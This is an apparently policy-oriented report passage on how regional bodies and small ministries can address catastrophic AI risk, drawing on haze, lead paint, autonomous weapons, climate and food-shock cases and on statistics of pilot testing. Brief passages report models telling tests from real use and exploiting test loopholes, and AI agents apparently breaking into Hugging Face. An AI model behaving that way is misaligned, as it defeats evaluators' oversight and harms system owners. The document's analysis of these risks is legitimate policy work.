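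### How a regional body gets an issue onto national agendas

A regional body can get around this problem by making AI risk part of somebody's job. The three main ways to do so are a shared text, a deadline, and questions from counterparts in other member governments.

Officials can copy wording from a shared text and cite its commitment when they ask for staff. A deadline makes someone responsible for reporting by a certain date. Having nothing to report is embarrassing when a peer asks, usually a minister from a neighbouring country. Ministers can ignore a consultant's letter more easily than a question from a counterpart they will see again at the next meeting.

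In June 2026, ministers and officials from Latin America and the Caribbean met in the Dominican Republic, adopted the Declaration of Santo Domingo on AI and endorsed a roadmap for 2026–2027, according to EIN Presswire's *Caribbean Voices Shape the Future of Ethical AI at Regional Summit* (2026). Barbados and Jamaica both sent delegations. The meeting was about AI ethics, which does not necessarily include catastrophic risk.

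Segun and colleagues want the African Union to hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security. They also propose an African AI safety institute and an early warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages. The forum would probably do the most for agenda-setting, because ministers would know the question would return every year. The institute and the warning system would give officials something to report.

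### The ASEAN haze agreement

Southeast Asia's attempt to control haze is a good test of whether regional pressure works, though haze is an imperfect analogy for AI. The smoke comes mainly from Indonesia, where people burn forest and peatland to clear land for crops, and the wind carries it to Singapore, Malaysia and Brunei. In 2002 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed a legally binding agreement to prevent and monitor the fires.

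ASEAN's haze agreement came into force in 2003, but Indonesia, where it mattered most, did not ratify it until 2014 (The Straits Times, *Why has ASEAN struggled to tackle haze*). The agreement leaves enforcement to each government and provides no penalties. ASEAN missed its 2020 deadline for ending cross-border haze and later set a new one for 2030.

Neighbouring governments have repeatedly asked Indonesia to curb the fires that send haze across its borders, with mixed results. In 2015, fires burned about 2.6 million hectares in Indonesia and cost the country some $16 billion, and a Harvard study linked the haze to more than 100,000 early deaths in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. Under pressure from its neighbours, Indonesia restricted new plantations and set up an agency to restore peatland. Forestry experts credited these measures with reducing fires, according to The Straits Times'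 *As El Nino fuels fire risk, South-east Asia prepares for haze crisis*. But Indonesia's own losses were so large that it might have acted without that pressure. When Malaysia complained in 2023, Indonesia's environment minister replied that "we are working not based upon Malaysia's request", according to South China Morning Post's *Indonesia says no transboundary haze to Malaysia*.

The 2026 fire season tested the system again. In June, a Singapore think tank issued its highest haze warning, and CNA's *High risk of severe haze for rest of 2026 amid El Nino* (2026) reported that Indonesian officials were worried about cuts to firefighting budgets. In October, Singapore had 18 consecutive days of unhealthy air. The Straits Times' *S’pore will work with ASEAN members to establish haze centre* (2026) reported that Singapore offered help on 16 October and Indonesia declined three days later.

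The regional centre meant to coordinate such help could not begin work until six members had ratified its founding agreement, and Singapore itself had still not ratified it in early November. The two governments made faster progress on their own, announcing a joint task force on 27 October to investigate companies linked to the fires, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for stronger action against haze as 2027 ASEAN chair* (2026).

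ASEAN's efforts have improved monitoring and early warning. Simon Tay, who chairs the think tank, told The Straits Times that "we have become much better at tracking fires than preventing them". Haze stayed on the regional agenda for more than twenty years, but only Indonesia could stop most of the fires, and its neighbours could not force it to.

### Declarations on autonomous weapons

Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean have used regional texts to press for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Costa Rica, which has no army, hosted a conference on these weapons in San José in February 2023. The resulting Belén Communiqué called for urgent negotiation of a binding international agreement. It was the first regional statement on autonomous weapons outside the UN, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Significant act of political leadership*.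 The communiqué was issued on behalf of 33 states, although 29 attended the conference, according to Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*.

Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* points out that the communiqué set a common goal but no roadmap. The communiqué also brought in Caribbean states that had no seat in the main negotiations, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

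Other regional bodies followed. ICRC's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, a speech by the Red Cross committee's director for the Americas, lists texts that year from the Organization of American States, a Central American intergovernmental body and the Central American Parliament. CARICOM then adopted a declaration, which a Costa Rican ambassador called a step forward from Belén, according to SGI's *The Caribbean Community holds a regional conference exploring the human impacts*. Four more texts in one year suggest that a shared text can spread quickly when governments can adopt it without hiring anyone or changing domestic practice.

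At UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among seven countries that proposed formal treaty negotiations, and about 100 countries supported binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan and that the convention requires consensus. Governments instead agreed to spend two years developing an instrument that may or may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

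The declarations helped form a coalition and gave small states a common position. Their effect in Geneva is harder to judge, since Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand backed the same proposal from outside the region. A month earlier, 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto. So far the declarations have not stopped anyone from building or using the weapons.

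### Latin America and the African Union

The main study of how regional organisation affects work on catastrophic AI risk is *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, published in July 2026. It compares Latin America, which has no common AI framework, with the African Union, which adopted a continental strategy in 2024. The students reviewed published work, surveyed experts and interviewed some of them. In Latin America, they focused on Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay.

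Seventeen experts answered the general survey, including diplomats, technical specialists and academics. On a ten-point scale of worry about catastrophic AI risk, 82 percent chose six or higher. The researchers defined catastrophe broadly enough to include large-scale disinformation and economic disruption, so the experts were not all worrying about mass death or loss of control. They rated military uses as the most severe danger. They most often chose a lack of political priority as the main limit on their ability to prepare for AI risks, followed by shortages of legal authority and money.

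The experts surveyed also thought that training, incident reporting and a shared classification of risks were the most feasible forms of cooperation between countries, and that sharing computing power or details of advanced models was the least feasible. This favours something like the warning desk, which needs reports from its members but no access to the inside of an AI model.

Among the Latin American respondents, 77.8 percent saw the lack of a regional framework as a constraint. They were split almost evenly over whether the UN's regional economic commission, CEPAL, or the trade bloc Mercosur should lead. Most (55.6 percent) put the chance of meaningful agreement on AI standards within two or three years at only two out of five. These percentages are consistent with a group of just nine people, in which 55.6 percent would be five.

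Ebner and colleagues recommend that Latin America start with non-binding agreements and learn from the African Union. Their evidence on the African Union is thin. Several African experts cancelled their interviews or did not reply, so the comparison relies heavily on the Union's own documents and meetings. These show that African governments can agree on a continental text, but not that the text changed what ministries do.

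Africa isn't clearly ahead on national figures either. In the 2026 Global Index, South and Central American countries were much more likely than African ones to have a framework covering AI safety, though less likely to have acted on it. A continental strategy may help governments act, but governments have evidently been able to write national rules without one. One interviewee even thought the lack of a strong framework gave Latin American countries useful flexibility.

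### Shared computing power

Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most advanced AI. Xinhua reported that governments, companies and philanthropies would work together to give each country a basic level of computing power. Sharing makes sense for countries that need the chips only occasionally. Five governments that would each use a machine one day a week can buy one instead of five.

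Such a pool, for example in the Caribbean or West Africa, could realistically test how existing models behave in local languages or help analyse an attack, but it would not let a group of poor countries build frontier AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that Europe and other well-resourced countries could probably build competitive models if they combined their computing capacity, but that even they would probably need much more investment to keep up.

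This would improve safety only if somebody used the chips for safety tests. Universities, start-ups and ministries will want time on them for other work, and safety tests could have to wait. Governments could reserve a tenth of the hours for testing and incident response when they sign the agreement, before other users come to depend on the whole pool. They would also have to pay people to run the tests, which may be harder than getting a donor to buy the machines.

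A shared computing pool also creates some risks. If several governments run essential services on it, one attack could interrupt them all. If nobody checks who is using it, it becomes the lightly regulated computing site that neighbours should worry about. Some governments may also be reluctant to depend on machines in another country. Graeme Thomson of World Digital Governance argued at a Caribbean forum in July that sharing infrastructure was a way of "exercising sovereignty intelligently", according to the Jamaica Gleaner. Ministers are more likely to accept sharing if they know in advance who gets priority in an emergency.

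### Danger from outside the region

The main limit of the regional argument is that most catastrophic AI risk starts outside the region. Haze begins in an ASEAN country, whose ministers meet their neighbours several times a year, but no Caribbean or West African minister has a regional colleague who can tell an American or Chinese AI company to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that international coordination works only if it covers the people and activities that create the danger.

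Some of the danger arises locally, as Amandeep Singh Gill told Goldberg. Neighbours can prevent part of it, for instance by agreeing not to let AI control a shared power grid without human supervision or by setting common rules for large computing sites, but such measures would do little about a system that escaped from a laboratory in California.

For dangers that start outside the region, the argument is much stronger for joint preparation than for prevention. Neighbours can practise for a shared payment failure, agree who will call whom at night, and keep spare equipment that any of them can borrow. Few countries seem to have done enough of this. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found clear gaps in cross-border exercises, and that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

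The argument also supports joint bargaining, though a region's influence depends on its size. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records a discussion in which speakers named ASEAN's AI Safety Network as an example of how countries can pool resources and use their markets to shape AI safety. ASEAN has well over 600 million people. CARICOM has fewer than 20 million, most of them in Haiti, so threatening to keep a product out would be much less effective. A larger alliance could be hard to hold together. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) argues that developing countries are unlikely to unite on AI because of gaps in computing power, money and influence.

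Small regions will do better with requests that take companies little effort. For example, a developer might agree to report any dangerous flaw it finds to a single Caribbean office, because that means one call instead of fifteen.

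## Evidence from local pilots

A finance minister asked to help pay for a regional warning desk may first want proof that the country has a problem. A small local pilot can provide some. Ministers can easily dismiss a foreign report about AI because it describes other countries' hospitals, suppliers and budgets. But if officers test the chatbot that a local hospital uses and it recommends a dangerous dose in the national language, the health minister cannot dismiss the result for that reason. The test also shows whether local staff can do the work and how much it costs.

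### Lead paint in Malawi

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity founded in 2020, used a local test to get lead paint onto the agenda in Malawi. Lead harms children's brains even in small amounts. Malawi already had a standard limiting lead in paint, but the Malawi Bureau of Standards was not checking paint for lead. According to LEEP, nobody had shown that lead paint was common in the country's shops.

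LEEP bought solvent-based household paints in Malawi and had a laboratory measure their lead content. Manufacturers are most likely to use lead in this kind of paint, especially in bright colours such as yellow. The UN Environment Programme recommends a limit of 90 parts per million. LEEP reported that more than half of the paints it tested contained dangerous levels of lead.

When LEEP took the results to the bureau in 2021, officials agreed to start monitoring lead in paint. LEEP also offered manufacturers technical help to replace their lead ingredients. It later repeated the study and estimated that brands containing lead had fallen from about two-thirds of the market to about one-third.

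All these figures come from the advocates. LEEP chose the paints, ran both studies and estimated the market shares, and it raises money partly by citing its success in Malawi. The lead measurements are the most trustworthy, because anyone could buy the same paint and have another laboratory test it. It is harder to know how much of the later change LEEP caused, since there was no comparison country and some manufacturers might have changed their recipes anyway. LEEP's estimate that its work protects a child for $1.66 is even less certain, because it depends on how long lead paint would otherwise have stayed on sale.

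Even so, the case shows why a small test can work quickly. The bureau already had a standard and was responsible for applying it, so officials did not have to draft a law or create an agency. The problem was also easy to demonstrate because the amount of lead in paint does not depend on who tests it, whereas an AI model can give different answers to the same question.

### Reminder letters in Brazil

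The best evidence that research can change what a government does comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities there. One began at a 2016 convention for recently elected mayors, where researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described several trials of such letters, including one in Peru in which a simple reminder had raised tax compliance by 10 percent. Mayors left with a printed summary.

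About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending reminders. In the comparison group, 32 percent of municipalities were sending them. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points, or about 4 points when averaged across all those invited.

The conditions favoured adoption. The letters were cheap, easy to send and likely to bring in money, and the mayors trusted the organisation that ran the convention. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may also have worked partly by reminding mayors about unpaid taxes. A minister would probably be slower to adopt a safety measure that costs money and guards against something that may never happen.

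The other experiment tested how 764 municipal officials, almost half of them mayors, reacted to studies of early-childhood programmes. Each official first guessed how much such a programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. They then received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what a particular study had found. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36. After seeing a result, officials typically moved their guess about a third of the way towards it, although 28 percent did not change their guess.

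The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but they gave studies from Jamaica and Colombia no more weight than American ones. This does not fit the assumption that officials prefer evidence from countries like their own. The experiment could not test whether they would have preferred a Brazilian study, because no comparable one existed.

### Whether local evidence counts for more

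To test the value of local evidence more directly, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024, *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*) asked 172 government officials and aid-agency staff to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical programmes for raising school enrolment. The programmes differed in their estimated effect, how and where researchers had studied them, and whether a local expert recommended them.

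In a later version of the paper, Vivalt and colleagues report that policymakers would accept an effect 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. They would choose a programme tested in another region over one tested in their own country only if its estimated effect was 5.8 points larger. Among 36 real cash-transfer programmes, the median effect on enrolment was 5.1 points, so these officials valued a local study about as much as the entire effect of a typical programme. *Evaluating Use of Evidence in U.S. State Governments* similarly found that civil servants in three American states preferred programmes with evidence from their own state.

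Other research gives less support to the idea. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed 1,713 local government employees in the United States pairs of imaginary programmes with 15 randomly varied features. Where a programme had been tested made relatively little difference. Employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable political conditions added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable ones, and a good fit with existing processes added 5.4. Only 0.7 percent of the people the researchers emailed replied, and an American city employee may see less difference between two cities than a Lao official sees between Vientiane and California.

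Officials may also say they value local evidence and then ignore it. Rao (2024) matched 128 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes in Latin America and the Caribbean with later spending on the same programmes. Better results did not lead to larger increases in spending.

An adviser should therefore not count on a pilot to persuade anyone just because it is local. It will probably be more persuasive if a respected local person helps to run it and if the remedy fits work that staff already do. For a hospital chatbot, the adviser might ask the chief pharmacist to write the test questions, and then propose that a nurse check every answer about doses. None of these studies involved a rare disaster, so they may overstate how much officials would respond to evidence about one.

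### Three pilots a small ministry could run

The hospital test would be the simplest. Pharmacists and nurses could write 300 questions in the national language, and two people could rate each answer independently. The testers should also ask the questions in English, because a model that fails in both languages has a more general problem. If each rating took three minutes, rating the national-language answers would take 30 hours of work.

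The computing should be affordable. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) recommend open-source tools such as Inspect, which Britain's AI safety institute built for running such tests. They quote a price of $10 per million tokens of output (tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for). At that price, 50 million tokens would cost $500, although they say a project using that many could cost $6,000 a month. A test with 300 questions would use far fewer tokens.

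An incident exercise with a bank or power company would test people instead of a model. The organiser tells staff that an AI agent has got into the payment system and that the foreign supplier is not answering the phone. Staff must work out who has the authority to shut the system down, then restore a backup on a spare machine while somebody records how long it takes. They might discover that the only employee with the password is on leave, a problem that would be easy to fix.

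To test a reporting line, one officer could spend three months collecting reports of AI failures and AI-assisted attacks from five hospitals and three banks. The officer would record how many reports came in, how many they could verify and how many hours the work took. These figures would help the ministry decide whether a permanent reporting duty is realistic.

If no reports come in, there may have been no incidents, or staff may be afraid of blame. With the directors' permission, the officer could plant ten harmless fake incidents and count how many of them staff report. If staff report only two, most real incidents are probably going unreported too.

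### Joint tests in ten languages

AI safety institutes have already run a much larger version of the language test. In 2025 Singapore's institute led an exercise with partners from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two publicly downloadable models in English, French, Cantonese, Mandarin, Farsi, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety rules.

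The models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. Human reviewers and an AI system both judged the answers and did not always agree, so a ministry that relied on automatic scoring to save money could miss dangerous answers in its own language. The testers also concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to local culture, since a literal translation may not resemble anything a local criminal would ask.

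This is good evidence that an English safety test is not enough for a Kenyan or Malaysian user. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because most of the prompts concerned ordinary crimes and privacy. The institutes' next joint exercise moved closer to the severe cases by testing whether AI agents would commit fraud, leak sensitive information or carry out cyberattacks.

### Choosing a danger worth testing

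A ministry that can afford only one pilot a year should focus it on a serious risk. Ireri and colleagues, several of whom work at the ILINA Program in Nairobi, offer a way to identify severe AI risks in African countries. They count harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, kills hundreds within a few weeks, or costs a country 5 percent of its annual economic output.

The 5 percent rule uses a share of annual output because AI companies' own thresholds make little sense for small economies. Anthropic and OpenAI refer to damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6 percent of Britain's annual output but roughly 150 percent of Kenya's. The rule would set the threshold at about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe. It covers more than catastrophic AI risk, since São Tomé could lose $41 million without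 mass death or the collapse of essential systems.

The harm must also pass two tests. The first, amplification, requires that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. The ransomware attack that shut down Costa Rican ministries in 2022 would fail this test because criminals carried it out without today's AI. The second, suddenness, requires that the harm arrive too fast for normal institutions to cope. A thousand deaths spread over ten years would not count, even if AI caused all of them.

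These tests help concentrate scarce staff on a few dangers, but it is hard to judge in advance whether AI will amplify a danger. Nobody can be certain whether a future gang would have failed without AI, so a ministry that demanded proof might ignore an attack that AI makes twice as likely. Ireri and colleagues also accept that their approach of looking for existing dangers that AI could worsen may miss entirely new ones.

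To work out how an existing danger could become severe, they look at the hazard, the weaknesses that let it do damage, and how exposed people and systems are to it. They then match methods of threat modelling, the structured study of how something could go wrong, to common constraints.

| Constraint | Suggested method | What the ministry would do |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | Reference class forecasting and scenario planning | Look up similar past events, adjust for what AI changes, and check whether the planned response would work in several possible futures. |
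| Few people online | Scenario planning | Trace how AI harm could reach people indirectly, for example through radio or text messages. |
| Few AI specialists | Structured expert elicitation | Ask outside experts what a model can do and local experts what would happen if somebody used it that way. |
| Weak state institutions | System-theoretic process analysis | Map who controls each part of a system and how that control could fail. |
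| Armed conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | Combine several methods to study how AI could make existing violence worse. |

The four-officer ministry could start with the method that takes the least staff time. One officer might spend a week listing every long outage of payment systems or power in the region over the past ten years, with its cause and cost. If several began with a flaw in a foreign supplier's software, an AI agent that finds such flaws faster would be a good subject for the exercise with the bank.

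System-theoretic process analysis would probably reveal more. It might show, for example, that an operator cannot stop an AI agent when the internet connection drops, so the agent needs to stop by itself. But Ireri and colleagues say the method needs a lot of resources and good knowledge of the system, which a weak state may not have. Their paper proposes these methods without testing them, so it is unclear how well a small ministry could use any of them.

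They argue that misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, takes the same forms in Africa as elsewhere. But they think unfamiliar languages and conditions may expose it. A local pilot could therefore find a fault that also matters to users in London, which gives the developer a reason to listen.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the hospital chatbot answers all 300 questions safely. The minister may conclude that it is safe, but the test supports a much weaker claim. If the true chance of a dangerous answer is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

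(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

If 300 trials produce no dangerous answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 percent. If the hospital's patients ask 20,000 questions a month, the result is compatible with as many as 200 dangerous answers a month. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the hospital would need about 30,000 trials with no dangerous answers. At three minutes for each of two ratings, rating them would take 3,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

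An incident exercise provides even less statistical evidence. The shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers, so the upper bound on the failure rate has to be calculated with the exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of exercises, all successful. The bound is 95 percent after one exercise and still about 45 percent after five. Exercises are useful for finding weaknesses, but no ministry will run enough of them to prove that its response is reliable.

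Even these figures are optimistic, because they are valid only if the trials are independent. If the 300 questions are 30 questions each worded ten ways, the hospital may have learned little more than it would from 30 trials, for which the upper bound is about 10 percent.

The calculation also assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions, but an attacker would search for the rare wording that works. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and an AI agent could make that many attempts quickly.

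AI systems also change between tests. A supplier may replace the model behind a chatbot without telling the hospital, and the old results will be weak evidence about the new model. Other changes could matter just as much, such as connecting the chatbot to patients' records so that it can book treatment as well as answer questions.

Ireri and colleagues cite the campaign against malaria as a warning against generalizing too far from local results. In 1955 the World Health Organization launched a global programme to eradicate the disease and used much the same approach almost everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where more people were exposed and health systems were weaker. The early local successes were real, but they were achieved under too few of the conditions that the programme later faced.

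A pilot can show that a problem exists much more easily than it can show that a system is safe. One dangerous answer proves that a chatbot can give one, but even after hundreds of safe answers, rare failures remain possible. This helps advocates, but it can also tempt them to test ten systems and publish only the one that failed, so they should report how many they tested.

### Reporting a pilot without false reassurance

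A pilot that reveals no problems could do harm if it takes AI risk off the agenda, and some evidence suggests that officials would draw too strong a conclusion from it. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 people, about a fifth of them policymakers and the rest aid-agency staff and researchers. Most took part at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank.

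Participants, who included policymakers and researchers, estimated how much an imaginary programme would raise school enrolment and how likely each possible result was. They then saw new results, including one much better or much worse than they had expected, and revised their estimates. The new results came with narrow margins of error, wide ones or none. Participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and gave too little weight to the margins of error. Someone with both biases could expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than the evidence justified, with a range of likely values 31 percent too narrow. Policymakers were not noticeably more biased than researchers.

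The same preference for good news did not appear in the Brazilian experiment, so that result is less secure. But Hjort and colleagues also found that officials paid less attention to the size of a study than they should have. The Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one, yet officials gave it only 1.8 times as much weight, by the researchers' rough calculation. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports that most of the 3,500 mayors and councillors in experiments across six Western democracies treated unreliable evidence as informative.

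The way researchers present a result can help. Vivalt and Coville found that people understood uncertainty better when they saw the number of participants than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. The hospital could therefore report its results like this:

> We asked the chatbot 300 questions in the national language on 4 March and found no dangerous answers. As many as 1 in 100 answers to similar questions could still be dangerous. We did not test deliberate attacks. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

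The report should also give plain counts for any improvement. Spohn and colleagues found that describing a large effect as a percentage change, rather than in percentage points, made employees over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme. If dangerous answers fell from four in 300 to two in 300 after a software update, an adviser could truthfully say they had halved, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

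Before the test begins, the ministry and the hospital should agree what they will do about each possible result. For example, they could agree that a nurse must check all answers about doses if the chatbot gives one dangerous one, and that the chatbot can stay in use for six months before another test if the result is clean. Otherwise, a minister could call three failures acceptable to keep the chatbot in use, or cancel the next test after a clean result to save money.

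## Where comparisons with other policy issues fail

A minister who has seen the results of a local pilot may ask what other problem AI risk is like. An analogy usually suggests what to do. If AI risk is like lead paint, the ministry should test products and enforce a standard. If it is like climate change, the foreign ministry should join a coalition, and if it is like a volcanic eruption, the disaster office should prepare for the consequences. A bad analogy could lead the government to assign its only available officer to the wrong job.

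The table applies the same six tests to catastrophic AI risk and to four issues that have reached officials in small or thinly staffed governments. One of these issues is a global food shock, a sudden collapse of harvests around the world.

| Test | Lead paint | Regional haze | Climate change, for island states | Global food shock | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is harm already visible? | Yes, with a laboratory test | Yes, in most dry years | Yes, and growing | No, apart from smaller historical cases | Break-ins and fraud are, catastrophe is not |
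| Is the cause agreed? | Yes | Yes | Yes, among scientists | Mostly, though its likely size is disputed | For misuse, largely; for loss of control, no |
| Who controls the source? | Paint makers and importers | Landholders and the government, mainly in Indonesia | Large emitters abroad | Nuclear-armed states, or nobody | A few foreign companies and whoever uses their models |
| Can a local measure remove it? | Yes, from new paint | Only where the fires are | No, but it can reduce the damage | No, but it can reduce famine | No, but it can reduce some of the damage |
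| Can errors be undone? | Not for children already harmed, but the rule can be fixed | Partly, before the next fire season | Not for centuries | Not once people starve | Not once a dangerous model is public or control is lost |
| How bad is the worst case? | Lasting harm to many children | Many thousands of early deaths | Whole countries become uninhabitable | Most of humanity starves | Mass death or permanent loss of human control |

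The last column combines several dangers that work in different ways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates six of them, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control. Someone who uses AI to make a weapon follows a fairly direct path from intention to harm. Other disasters could come from small failures that interact in a tightly connected system, even though each part seems to work as intended. Analogies are more useful when an adviser applies them to one danger at a time.

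### Lead paint and haze

In Malawi, a charity's paint tests persuaded officials to start monitoring for lead. The lesson that transfers to AI is that a cheap measurement can prompt an agency to act when it already has the authority. A health ministry that buys a chatbot is in a similar position, because it can test the product and refuse to renew the contract.

The remedy for lead paint does not work for AI. A paint manufacturer can replace the lead ingredient, and a laboratory can confirm the change from a few tins. Nobody can make an AI model safe by removing one ingredient, and even 300 safe answers do not rule out a failure rate of up to 1 percent. AI models, unlike paint, can also behave differently when they are tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, found that models had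 become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

ASEAN kept haze from fires on its agenda for two decades and got better at tracking the fires, although only Indonesia could put most of them out. Governments that cannot stop AI risk at its source can still share warnings in the same way.

Governments can trace smoke haze back to a fire, but an AI-assisted attack may give no clue to where it started. Even OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. Haze also returns, so governments can improve their response the next time, but they might not get a second chance after an AI catastrophe.

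### Climate change and the island states

Small island states produce less than 1 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, and some could lose most of their land to the sea. In 1990 they formed the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), which now has 39 members, including Barbados, Vanuatu and the Maldives. Most could send only a handful of people to climate negotiations, so they shared the work and borrowed experts. FIELD, a group of environmental lawyers in London, advised the alliance in its early years, and the research institute Climate Analytics later helped with the science.

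The alliance has influenced several international agreements, usually after a long wait and in a weaker form than it wanted:

- In 1994 it proposed the first draft of a climate protocol, under which industrialised countries would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 settled on cuts of about 5 percent by 2008–2012.
- It campaigned to limit global warming to 1.5°C when larger countries preferred 2°C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits governments to stay well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to stop at 1.5°C.
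- In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on the alliance's behalf, that industrialised countries pay into an insurance pool for damage from rising seas. Governments agreed to create a fund for climate damage in 2022, and by the end of 2024 they had pledged less than $1 billion to it.

Vanuatu also led a campaign, started by Pacific law students, to ask the International Court of Justice what states are legally required to do about climate change. The UN General Assembly requested the court's opinion in 2023. In July 2025 the court advised that states have a legal duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and that a state which breaches this duty may owe compensation. The opinion is not binding, but lawyers can cite it in other cases.

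The island states' campaign has changed what governments promise much more clearly than it has changed emissions. The world released over 60 percent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 1990, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Emissions might have been higher still without the campaign.

Small states that worry about AI can copy the coalition and the borrowed experts. They can also make the moral claim Mottley made in Bridgetown, that they share the danger without having caused it.

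Other parts of the island states' strategy would be hard to repeat. They could campaign for a single number, 1.5°C, because scientists everywhere measure temperature in the same way. No comparable measure exists for how dangerous AI has become. The island states also had a permanent forum in the UN climate convention, to which nearly every country belongs. The convention works by consensus, so larger countries had a reason to listen to a group that made up almost a fifth of the UN's members. Finally, the Paris Agreement came 25 years after the alliance was founded, and AI systems may change beyond recognition in far less time.

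AI should in one way be easier to limit than emissions, because a limit on frontier AI would initially have to bind only a few companies, whereas cutting emissions means changing how billions of people travel, heat their homes and grow food. If the United States and China wanted a limit on frontier AI, they could probably impose it much faster than they could replace their power stations, but small states have little influence over whether they want one.

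### Planning for a food shock in Argentina

In the Argentine case, advocates asked a government to plan for a disaster that nobody alive has experienced. A nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could throw enough soot or dust into the upper atmosphere to greatly reduce the sunlight reaching the ground. Researchers call this an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario. Temperatures and rainfall would drop, and harvests could fail for years.

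*Food Security in Argentina* (2023), by Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a network of specialists in global catastrophes, proposed that the country prepare for the food shortages a nuclear war could cause. It drew on climate models of a war that produces 150 million tons of soot. World calorie production would fall by 80 to 90 percent, and about three-quarters of humanity could starve within two years. Argentina would suffer less than northern countries, but its crop yields could still fall by up to 73 percent. If the government did nothing, more than a million Argentines could die of hunger.

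The network held 11 interviews with experts and officials and narrowed 110 government offices to the ten that should take priority in planning. Some of its eight recommendations are ordinary emergency measures, such as plans for water supply, rationing and public communication. Others would change what Argentines produce and eat. Farmers would switch to crops that tolerate cold, people would eat grain that now goes to animals and biofuel, and paper mills would turn plant fibre into sugar.

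Silvia La Ruffa, who then ran Argentina's national system for managing disaster risk, wrote the proposal's foreword. She acknowledged that the national disaster plan did not cover the danger, invited the network to apply to join the system's advisory council, and hoped its recommendations would inform the next plan.

A new government took office in December 2023 and reorganised the state. La Ruffa had expected a plan for 2024–2030 and counted 19 technical commissions at work. República Argentina's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres 2025-2029* (2026) keeps ten. Its tables of threats for each region include earthquakes, floods, dam failures and pandemics, but not a loss of sunlight. An official had taken an interest in the danger, but it is not on the list that her successors work from. It is unclear whether they considered it and left it out or never discussed it.

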